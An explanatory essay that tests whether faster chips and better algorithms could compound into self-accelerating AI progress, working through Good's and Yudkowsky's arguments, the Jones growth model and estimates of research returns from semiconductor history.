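# Can faster hardware and better software compound into runaway AI progress? How to test the claim

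## The claim: faster computers and better algorithms improve each other

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. Writers who expect this process to run away point to improvements in both computers and algorithms (the procedures by which a computer learns or solves a problem). AI can help engineers make faster computers, and AI systems that do research finish their work sooner on those computers. AI can also find better algorithms, which let the same computer do more. Faster computers then speed up the search for better algorithms, which in turn speed up the design of computers. The claim is that these gains compound, so that progress keeps accelerating without outside help.

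*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two outcomes that "runaway" could describe. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps getting faster without anyone adding outside inputs such as staff or chips. An intelligence explosion, as the paper uses the term, means capabilities go to infinity in a finite time. Nothing physical goes to infinity, so self-sustaining acceleration is the outcome to test for. The older texts mostly focus on infinity, and it helps to see how they arrived at it.

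### Good's step from design to explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

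Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better machine might make only a small improvement or take a long time to do it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also showed how it could fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is smarter than its maker, as Good's argument requires, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input limits the feedback loop.

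Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the units used to measure it. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, challenges Good's argument with the record of computer chess. Over more than thirty years, computing capacity and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, while the programs' Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) rose roughly linearly. But a gap of 100 Elo points always means the same odds, about 64% to 36%, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. A test works better with quantities that have natural units, such as calculations, dollars and months.

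### The speed-doubling series

Computer speed has such units, which is much of the appeal of the hardware version. In the mailing-list post *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Yudkowsky (1996) argued that computing power doubles every two years, and that if the researchers run on computers, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. He concluded that computing power goes to infinity four years after researchers running on computers reach human equivalence.

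| Doubling | Researchers' speed while they work on it | Calendar time it takes | Total elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2× | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4× | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 8× | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 512× | 1.4 days | 3.996 years |
| 20th | 524,288× | 2 minutes | just under 4 years |

After each doubling, the time left until the end of year four equals the time that doubling took. The total approaches four years but never passes it, no matter how many doublings there are.

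Ray Solomonoff, one of the early AI researchers, had already published a less abrupt version in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In his model, human researchers start the process and machines join them as money allows. The size of the research community is c, with the human community as 1, and the computing power that a dollar buys is x. The community grows at the rate R·x, where R is yearly spending. The growth rate of x is proportional to c. The human community alone halves the price of computing every four years, so a community twice as large halves it every two.

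He said his numbers were guesses. A machine with the computing power of a human brain might cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand of them, his stand-in for the whole profession, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of ordinary price falls would bring that down to $100 million. Somebody who then spent $10 million a year would buy a tenth of a profession in the first year (R = 0.1), and the equation reaches infinity about 11 years later. Solving his equation shows that most of the growth comes at the very end. The community takes over five years to double, then reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9.

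Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, and he settled for growth by a factor of at least 100. Raising spending a hundredfold (from R = 0.01 to R = 1) shortens the wait from 21.5 years to 4.6, less than fivefold. The explosion depends on the assumption that doubling the researchers doubles progress. Trammell (2026) questions this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because two research teams can do the same work, and a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing. Solomonoff suggested the opposite in an afterthought, without offering data: the parts of one large machine would share everything they know, so n times the capacity would give much more than n times the output.

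### What the series takes for granted

Change one assumption in the doubling series and the four-year limit can vanish, so the assumptions are worth working through with numbers.

**All research time is thinking time.** Suppose a tenth of the original two years, about ten weeks, goes to a chip factory that doesn't speed up when the researchers do. Then no doubling can take less than ten weeks. At the end of year four, when the original series reaches infinity, the researchers are still working on their fourth doubling. After that they settle towards one doubling about every ten weeks. That would be ten times today's pace, a very large gain, but the acceleration would still have stopped. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) dealt with this problem by assuming that robots would give the researchers equally fast hands and sensors.

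**The claim assumes that each doubling takes the same effort.** If each doubling instead needs twice as much research as the one before (two researcher-years, then four, then eight), and the researchers also work twice as fast each time, then every doubling takes two calendar years and the doublings don't speed up. If the effort rises by only half each time, the total time for all the doublings still converges, but to eight years instead of the four it would take with constant effort. If the effort triples each time, each doubling takes longer than the last.

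The economist Robin Hanson objected early on that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter minds would take *longer* over the next step. Yudkowsky replied that outrunning any task requires no extra intelligence, only a "recursive Moore's Law" (Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, though people often use the term loosely for computing speed). But this assumes that each doubling takes a fixed two subjective years, which is itself a claim about how difficulty grows. Hanson (1996), answering under the same title, said that this claim needed its own argument, and his logic was right. Two years later Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, added that chip improvement had not sped up in proportion to the number of people working on it. He had no figures and asked the mailing list for some, which economists have since collected.

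The claim assumes that chip speed doesn't reach a permanent limit. A temporary stall matters less. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined chips stagnating for ten years' worth of research. If the stall comes after five doublings in speed, the researchers, who run on these chips, work 32 times faster and finish that research in under four months. Under a permanent limit, they would stay fast but stop getting faster.

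**The loop is much stronger if the researchers run on the chips they design** than if they are engineers who use computers. Yudkowsky guessed that the time for one doubling would rise from eighteen months to nineteen if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers, and fall to seventeen if they had computers from ten years ahead. (He did not work at Intel, and a commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines.) If the engineers were themselves software, chips from six doublings ahead would speed up their work 64-fold. AI systems that do research are software running on chips, so this stronger case is no longer far-fetched, but it applies only to the share of research they do.

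The baseline is also a little unclear, because the historical doubling time already includes some feedback. Sullivan (1998), in a reply to Hanson's post, noted that designers had been using programs for chip layout and simulation all along. Treating the doubling time as the pace of unaided human minds therefore counts that feedback twice.

In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) called the series an illustration of positive feedback and said it was not plausible as an actual scenario. The series can still serve as a template for a test, which would put in measured values for effort, delays and limits and check whether the calendar times still shrink.

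### Two premises, and why they multiply

Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion, in which the same mind runs faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which successive minds are better designed. He holds that the two are logically independent. Chips could keep doubling in speed while AI programs stayed the same, or algorithms could keep improving on chips that never changed. An end to chip progress would therefore refute the hardware premise but not the software premise.

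In his example combining gains in speed and intelligence, each machine spends two subjective years designing a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, and the whole process takes less than four years. Without the speed gains, it would take twenty. Greater intelligence could also speed up hardware progress, since a cleverer designer might find the next chip in less than two subjective years, which would offset some of the rising effort per doubling.

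In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec illustrated the arithmetic behind this with three improvements: a sorting algorithm that halves the calculation a job needs, a processor layout that gets twice the calculation from the same number of gates (the switches on a chip), and a circuit technology that fits twice as many gates into the same space. Together they give eight times the useful work. But he doubted that this holds in general, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect.

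Moravec's more striking result is that two sources of computing power can produce runaway growth together even when neither would alone. Suppose knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the world's total computing power. If only the power of each computer or only the number of computers rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential, which is fast but never reaches infinity. If both do, total power rises with the square of knowledge, and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. The same multiplication applies to chips and algorithms, so showing that neither the hardware loop nor the software loop would run away by itself does not show that they wouldn't run away together.

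### The terms, in one example

Compute is the amount of calculation used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A laboratory with 100 units of compute for the year might use 60 for trial runs that test ideas (its experiment compute) and the other 40 for the final training run of its model (its training compute).

In its trial runs, the laboratory finds a better training method that needs 20 units of compute instead of 40 to produce a model of the same capability. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, has therefore doubled. If the laboratory uses its full 40 units with the new method, it gets a model that would have needed 80 units with the old one. Its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is then 80 units.

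Next, chips deliver twice as much compute for the same money. The laboratory now has 200 units, puts 80 into training, and reaches an effective compute of 160, four times its starting level. Its experiment compute has also doubled, to 120, so the hardware loop directly helps the software loop by letting the laboratory try more ideas in the search for the next method.

Real gains in efficiency have been far larger than a doubling. On one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training needed to match the prediction accuracy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency on that measure doubled about every nine months, though they caution that a fuller accounting would look at what models can do and at whether the gains depend on scale. The whole loop also depends on how much better at research a model becomes with four times the effective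 compute, which the definitions don't settle.

### What a test has to answer

1. How can one write the loop as an equation, so that a measurable number decides between acceleration and fizzling out?
2. How much research has each gain in hardware cost, and how fast is that cost rising?
3. How much further can hardware go before physics stops it, and how quickly could anyone build it?
4. How fast do algorithms improve, and do the gains hold for small training runs as well as large ones?
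5. When the total input to software research doubles, how many times does algorithmic efficiency double?
6. Can more AI researchers make up for a shortage of experiment compute, or do they end up queueing for chips?
7. What happens when the hardware and software loops run together, each with its own delays?
8. Do the speed-ups that laboratories reported in 2026 reach the level at which progress would sustain its own acceleration?

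## Writing the loop as an equation

The doublings in such a series speed up if the number of researchers grows faster than the effort each doubling takes. Economists model this with a standard equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 in a model of economic growth. In the equation, the pace of progress depends on how much research people do and how far the technology has already come. More research brings faster progress, though not necessarily in proportion. Past progress usually makes further progress harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

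dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, for example algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time. L is the research input, which combines people, AI labour and experiment compute into one quantity.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases with input. Doubling the input doubles progress at λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 at λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

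The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. At β = 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage halves each time the technology doubles. At β = 2, the percentage falls to a quarter of its previous value with each doubling.

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. Growth stays steady only if L^λ and A^β rise at the same rate, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is the returns to research, r. If a field's research input doubles every four years and its technology doubles every two, r is 2. If the technology takes eight years to double, r is 0.5. Researchers can therefore estimate r from the history of human research, before AI has automated anything. Cunningham and colleagues note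 that this method is exact only while growth is steady, and they don't expect it to hold once AI starts to change the growth rate.

The number r is also how many times the technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If λ = 1, r is 1 when each doubling takes twice the effort of the one before, about 1.7 when it takes 1.5 times the effort, and 0.63 when it takes three times the effort.

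In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that r stays constant as a technology improves, and they defend the assumption with experience curves. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles, and for transistors and solar panels this has held for decades. But experience curves measure the effects of production, not research, and Eth and Davidson admit that a mistake in assuming a constant r could overturn their whole analysis. Ho and Whitfill (2025) are more critical. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they blame the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models, specifically Jones's model.

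### Letting AI do the research

So far L has come from outside the equation, since somebody has to hire the researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* closes the loop. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.) Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips, c, never grows. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = c·A. Put this into the growth rate and it becomes

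growth rate = c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines whether progress accelerates or slows. If λ > β, or equivalently r > 1, the growth rate rises as the technology improves, and progress accelerates. If r = 1, the growth rate is constant and progress is exponential. If r < 1, the growth rate falls and progress slows, but it never stops or reverses. The usual nicknames are "foom" for r > 1 and "fizzle" for r < 1.

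With β = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the equation gives:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 1.23 times as long | the same | 0.71 times as long |
| 2nd doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 5th doubling | 27.6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 10th doubling | 6.5 years | 12 months | 16 days |
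| Time for the first ten | 30 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| Time for infinitely many | never | never | 3.4 years |

The last entry is the sum 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 and so on, which converges just as the speed-doubling series did.

I chose β = 1 only to keep the arithmetic easy.

Setting β = 1, as the table does, means that r = 1.5 requires λ = 1.5. Twice the researchers would then make 2.8 times the progress, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes 7.7 times as long as the first. Eth and Davidson set λ = 1 in their examples, so an r of 0.7 makes each doubling 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the table. Whether doublings get faster or slower depends on r, but how much they change each time depends on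 the gap between λ and β, so two analysts who agree on r can still publish very different dates.

In the step L = c·A, A must measure how efficiently AI systems *run*, because that determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips. Much of the data on algorithms instead measures how efficiently AI systems are *trained*. Epoch AI warns that the threshold of 1 doesn't apply exactly to an r estimated from such data.

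### Why the infinity is not a forecast

In the right-hand column of the table, the 51st doubling takes less than a second. The software is by then about a quadrillion times as efficient as at the start, and the AI researchers would have to invent, test and install the next improvement within that second. This is the breakdown that Solomonoff warned of, and the useful question is which assumption fails first and how much progress happens before it does.

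One candidate is the assumption that extra researchers always help. Even with λ well below 1, the Jones model allows arbitrarily fast progress with enough researchers. Trammell thinks this is implausible. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. He adds a quantity to the model called parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or these tools, then limits progress.

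The outcome depends on how fast the tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the old result stands. If they fall behind the researchers but still improve faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell's change can therefore stop a loop with r above 1 from exploding, but it can't make one with r below 1 explode.

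β can't stay constant forever either. Eth and Davidson point out that a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so there is a best one, and r has to fall as researchers approach it. Nobody knows how far away that is. The model also treats research as pure thinking. If AI researchers need experiments, and better software doesn't make those experiments much cheaper, Epoch AI concedes that the simple threshold makes a runaway look more likely than it is.

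### Multiply along each path, then add

In real AI research, better algorithms lead to further improvements by more than one path. Cunningham and colleagues give a rule for combining these paths using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. The rule is to trace every path from the current level of algorithmic efficiency to its rate of improvement, multiply the elasticities along each path, add the products, and compare the total with 1.

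The comparison is with 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by efficiency. If both rise by 1%, the growth rate stays the same. It increases only if the improvement rises by more than 1% for each 1% rise in efficiency.

In the Jones model with AI researchers, past ideas affect new ones through two paths. The direct path has an elasticity of 1 − β. The other runs through the AI workforce and has an elasticity of λ, because 1% better software gives 1% more researchers, who produce λ% more progress. The total is 1 − β + λ, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so the rule reproduces the threshold at r = 1.

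Suppose, using invented numbers, that β is 0.7, so the direct path contributes 0.3. Suppose also that algorithms that are 1% better make a model 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.5%. This path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total is 0.7, so progress fizzles out.

Now suppose better algorithms also reduce the compute each trial run needs, so that a 1% gain gives the laboratory 1% more trial runs on the same chips, and these speed up improvement by 0.4%. The total becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates, although no single path is close to 1. It would be a mistake to *add* the elasticities along a path, which for the path through capability would give 1.3 and wrongly indicate a runaway.

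The rule also applies to partial automation. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition that r times the elasticity of research input to algorithmic efficiency must exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the elasticity of research input to any one ingredient equals that ingredient's share of spending. Suppose the effective AI workforce grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and AI labour makes up half of research spending. With r = 1.5, the product is 0.75, so progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration. For that, AI labour's share of spending would have to exceed two-thirds.

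Elasticities can also change over time, so an acceleration may be real but short. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For example, a training run might have two necessary stages that each use 50 units of compute, with AI good at improving only one of them. A tenfold gain in that stage cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A thousandfold gain cuts it to about 50, and no gain can bring it below 50. The loop may pass the test early on, but the elasticity from the improving stage to the whole run shrinks towards zero. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double in speed.

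The loop depends only on abilities that help improve algorithms. AI could therefore pass the test by getting better and better at well-defined optimization problems, even if its progress at messier work stayed slow.

Adding the paths together works as long as algorithmic efficiency is the only quantity that builds up over time. If chips and data build up too, the test requires calculating all three together.

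### A large speed-up does not prove a runaway

Full automation of AI research, or a large research speed-up, does not prove that progress will sustain its own acceleration, and treating it as proof is the most common error in this debate. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls the inference from automated research to superintelligence soon afterwards "almost the default story of AI progress". In the equation, full automation lets the research input grow with A but does not change β. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish automation from self-sustaining acceleration. They define research as automatable when AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost, which leaves open whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

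Two imaginary laboratories both have β = 1, and in both, human researchers have been doubling algorithmic efficiency every 12 months. Sprint Lab automates all its research and becomes ten times faster overnight, but its r is 0.7. Its next doubling takes 1.2 months, the one after that takes 1.5, and the twelfth is back to almost 12. Creep Lab also automates all its research, but its AI researchers are only 10% faster than the people they replace, so its next doubling takes 10.9 months. Its r is 1.5, so the following three doublings take 7.7, 5.5 and 3.9 months.

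Sprint Lab stays ahead for about three years. Creep Lab then overtakes it, when both have improved roughly a thousandfold. A little over a month later, Creep Lab's series reaches infinity, at which point the model breaks down. Someone who looked only at the first year's speed-up would have worried about Sprint Lab instead.

A fizzle could still do harm. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Systems that could already do all the research themselves would therefore improve thirtyfold in about 300 days. Someone worried about whether institutions can keep up has reason to care about Sprint Lab as well.

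A similar mistake is to credit the loop for accelerating progress that came from the laboratory hiring more people or buying more chips. In practice these outside inputs never stay fixed, so an analyst has to estimate and remove their contribution before judging the loop's effect.

### More throughput, and the limit set by the development cycle

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the speed of progress from the strength of the loop. He defines a reproduction number, which works much like the one for an epidemic:

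R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly a small gain in AI research ability raises later research productivity. Chi (χ) is the fraction of this effect that remains after testing, training and deployment, and sigma (σ) is the rate at which progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles, while if R is below 1, its effects die away.

His R is closely related to r. If AI does all the research and capability means the logarithm of A, then a is the Jones model's λ and σ is its β. R then equals r if none of the effect is lost. If 40% is lost because, say, people can't review the AI's work fast enough, an r of 1.5 becomes an R of 0.9.

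The formula doesn't include throughput, the amount of development a laboratory does in a year. More money, staff or chips bring more gains per year, but they also use up the easy ideas sooner, and in Burtsev's basic model the two effects cancel. A laboratory can therefore double its pace without moving any closer to the threshold. He allows that extra compute could bring it closer indirectly, for instance by helping more of the AI's ideas survive testing.

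Above the threshold, higher throughput speeds up the amplification, but only up to a limit. An improvement can't contribute to the next one until it is part of a new model that is ready for work. If this cycle takes time τ (tau), the rate of amplification can't exceed ln(R)/τ.

Take R = 1.5 and a cycle of half a year. The cap is ln(1.5)/0.5, or 0.81 per year, which means that a small lead in capability can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. You can get there without logarithms: two cycles fit into a year, each multiplies the lead by 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. (The lead is what multiplies here, meaning the extra capability compared with the path the laboratory was already on. Total capability doesn't grow 2.25-fold.)

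In Burtsev's equation, extra throughput quickly loses its effect. At a throughput where rising difficulty alone would shrink a lead by 63% in a year, setting R = 1.5 makes the lead grow by 34% a year instead. Doubling the throughput raises that growth to 53%, and ten times the original throughput raises it to 97%, but no amount of throughput takes it past 125%. Cutting the cycle from six months to three raises this limit, so the lead could multiply by up to 1.5⁴, or about five, each year.

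The half-year cycle is Burtsev's assumption, and he says no direct estimates exist for the gain or the rate of hardening in his scenarios. The scenarios still illustrate how the threshold relates to the speed of progress. In one, R stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback brings the higher of his two capability milestones forward from 96 years to 74. In another, R rises slightly above 1 for a while and falls back before the lower milestone, which still arrives after 13 years instead of 24. He concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop has passed its threshold.

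Measuring one laboratory at a time can also mislead. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The feedback would die out in either laboratory alone, but the two together have an R of 1.1.

The cap is less firm if τ can shrink. Eth and Davidson think it can, because a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, it could train in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75%, they fit into eight months. But the part of a gain used to shorten runs can't also improve models, so progress accelerates less than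 it would if training took no time. Using a separate toy model, Davidson estimates that the need for training multiplies the time from fully automated AI research to superhuman AI by between one and three.

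## What each hardware gain has cost in research

Chips are good for estimating r because they improved at a steady pace for decades and company accounts record what the research cost. That pace is known as Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law describes what the industry achieved, and companies also used it as a planning target, but no law of physics requires it.

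### Counting the researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how much research the doublings took. It added up the research spending of chip companies and their equipment makers, then divided the total by the wage of highly educated workers. The result, called the "effective number of researchers", is the number of people the money could have hired. If a skilled researcher earns $100,000, a company that spends $10 million on research counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs only 60 and spends the rest on microscopes.

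On this measure, keeping chip density doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Density grew by around 35% a year, according to a draft of the same paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017).

One can get r by counting doublings:

- From 1971 to 2014 is 43 years. At one doubling every two years, density doubled 21.5 times.
- An 18-fold rise in research effort is about 4.2 doublings, or one every 10.3 years.
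- 21.5 divided by 4.2 is about 5, so r is about 5.

Dividing the growth rates gives the same answer, since 35% divided by effort's growth of about 7% a year is 5. But the 35% is a continuously compounded rate. Something that doubles every two years grows by 41% from one year to the next, and dividing 41 by 7 gives an r of about 6, a problem that counting doublings avoids.

### Ideas got harder to find, and r is still 5

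Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Since growth held steady while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, productivity fell 18-fold. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a literature review from What's New Under the Sun, describes rising research effort per improvement across varied fields. In a follow-up cited by the research blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found the same pattern outside the United States.

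Research rose 18-fold over 21.5 doublings, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before. A hardware loop fizzles out if each doubling needs more than twice the research of the one before, and chips were far below that threshold.

Yudkowsky's speed-doubling series assumes that the researchers are software running on the chips they design. Suppose each doubling also needs 14% more research than the one before. The first doubling still takes two years. The second takes about 14 months, because the researchers now work twice as fast, and the third takes eight months. The whole infinite series takes 4.7 years, compared with four in the original. On these figures, the growing difficulty that Hanson raised delays the explosion by only eight months.

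Falling research productivity is generally a poor guide to r. According to the 2017 draft, research effort across the whole US economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity has fallen 48-fold. If the economy's overall efficiency grew by 1% to 2% a year, r was between 0.2 and 0.5. Research productivity fell steeply in both chips and the wider economy, yet r is at least ten times higher for chips. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so fast in chips because research effort rose so sharply, and the industry used up the easier ideas sooner.

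The chip industry needed ever more researchers to keep up a constant pace of progress. Suppose it had kept its 1971 research workforce for all 43 years. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers (λ = 1), the Jones equation gives about ten doublings instead of 21.5, and by the end each doubling would have taken nearly eight years. This is why Cunningham and colleagues place semiconductors, like agriculture, below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration when only past progress feeds back into research.

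AI systems doing chip research would add the missing feedback. By the rule for partial automation, AI labour and other inputs that grow in proportion to chip performance would have to make up more than a fifth of chip research spending if r is 5, compared with more than two-thirds when r was 1.5.

### The answer depends on what counts as a better chip

Transistor density is easy to measure, but nobody buys density for its own sake. The value of r also depends on the unit chosen. If transistors become half as wide and half as long, four times as many fit into the same area, so each halving of width counts as two doublings of density. Measured by width, chips improved by one doubling every four years and r is 2.6, which is half its value when measured by density, even though the history and the researchers are the same.

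The natural measure of hardware progress in the loop is how much calculation a dollar buys, because that determines how much AI research the same budget can run. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, or on similar chips. Across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that calculation speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. It grew more slowly for the top GPUs and faster for those that machine-learning researchers typically used.

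For more recent chips, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled in speed every 1.44 years for calculations with 16-bit numbers and every 1.69 years for 32-bit numbers. The table compares these doubling times with the 10.3 years research effort took to double.

| Measure of progress | Doubling time | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
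| Transistor width (time to halve) | 4 years | 2.6 |
| Transistor density | 2 years | 5.2 |
| Speed per dollar, all GPUs | 2.5 years | 4.1 |
| Speed per dollar, top GPUs | 2.95 years | 3.5 |
| Speed per dollar, GPUs typical of machine-learning research | 2.07 years | 5.0 |
| Speed per Nvidia data-centre GPU, 16-bit | 1.44 years | 7.2 |
| Speed per Nvidia data-centre GPU, 32-bit | 1.69 years | 6.1 |

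The GPU rows are rough, because the research figures cover the whole chip industry and stop in 2014. If GPU research grew faster than research across the industry, the true r is lower.

The two Nvidia rows have the highest r, but they are also the least useful for the loop because they measure speed per chip and leave out the price. A laboratory with a fixed budget gains nothing from a chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much.

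Part of the recent progress in AI chips also comes from using shorter numbers. A chip can often do about twice as many calculations per second when each number has half as many bits, and AI models still work surprisingly well with the shorter numbers. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law predicts. The 2026 GPU paper argues that Huang's law mixes figures for 16-bit numbers with figures for numbers as short as 4 bits, and so gives a growth estimate nearly double the paper's own. Shorter numbers do benefit AI, but this kind of gain can hardly continue for decades, because 16 bits can be halved only four times before reaching a single bit.

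Prices can mislead too, because they include the seller's margin. Epoch AI's newer series covers AI chips sold from 2023 to the end of 2025 and counts "bit-operations" to adjust for the length of the numbers. Google's TPU v6e was the best value, at 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar. The average purchase was worse value because most of the money goes to Nvidia, which charges a relatively high margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, performance per dollar would jump even if the chips stayed the same. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (Our World in Data, 2025) also warns that such figures usually give a theoretical peak speed and leave out electricity, cooling and buildings.

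### How wrong could the research count be?

The estimated rise in research effort fell from 75-fold in the 2017 draft to 18-fold in the published paper. A 75-fold rise is 6.2 doublings, so using the draft's figure would lower r from about 5 to 3.5.

The result also depends on which firms are counted. Intel was only about three years old in 1971, so its research budget grew much faster than the industry's. An analyst who counted only Intel would overstate the growth in research effort and get a much lower r. Counting the whole industry would show that some of this research had merely moved from older companies to Intel.

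Leaving suppliers out of the count matters less than it might seem, because r depends on the growth of research effort, not its level. If the true effort was twice the measured effort in every year, r would be the same. An omission lowers r only if the missing research grew faster than the rest, for example because chip companies handed more and more of their work to suppliers outside the count. Even if this happened so much that research effort really rose 180-fold, r would still be 2.9. For r to fall to 1, research effort must have risen as much as density did, about three million-fold.

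Dividing all spending by wages is a less obvious error, because chip companies also spend research money on computers, which became much cheaper while wages rose. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this in AI research, where no standard price index fits because compute prices fall quickly and wages don't. They propose averaging the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of chip research spending went on computing that halved in price every two years relative to wages. In continuously compounded rates, the quantity of computing would then have grown by about 42% a year and everything else by 7%. The weighted average would be about 10%, which lowers r to 3.4.

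The count also leaves out what companies spend on production, though it includes the equipment they buy for research. If engineers improved chips partly by making billions of them and learning from the faults, an r of 5 counts some production gains as research gains. AI researchers who only thought faster would not get those gains at the same pace.

Updating the estimate with the latest data can also make r look too low. If the AI boom made chip research double every three years while speed per dollar kept doubling every 2.07 years, the ratio of the two would give an r of only 1.4. But research takes years to reach a finished product, so much of the new spending would not yet have improved chips. The ratio is reliable over decades of steady growth but not in the middle of a boom. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still cite Bloom and colleagues for semiconductors.

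### People added slowly, machines added fast

People did the historical research, and companies increased their number by about 7% a year. An AI loop would add machines, perhaps very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues assume that progress depends only on total research input, whether people or machines supply it. This lets them apply results from human research to AI, but the historical data can't confirm the assumption.

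From a history of steady growth, we can also learn only r, the ratio of λ (the benefit of extra researchers) to β (the rate at which ideas get harder). An r of 5 could mean that λ is 1 and β is 0.2, or that λ is 0.2 and β is 0.04. A sudden tenfold increase in researchers would speed up progress tenfold in the first case and by a factor of only 1.6 in the second. If the researchers run on the chips and the first doubling takes two years, the infinite series of doublings takes 4.7 years in the first case and 19 in the second. Both cases count as self-sustaining acceleration, but only the first resembles the explosion that Yudkowsky described.

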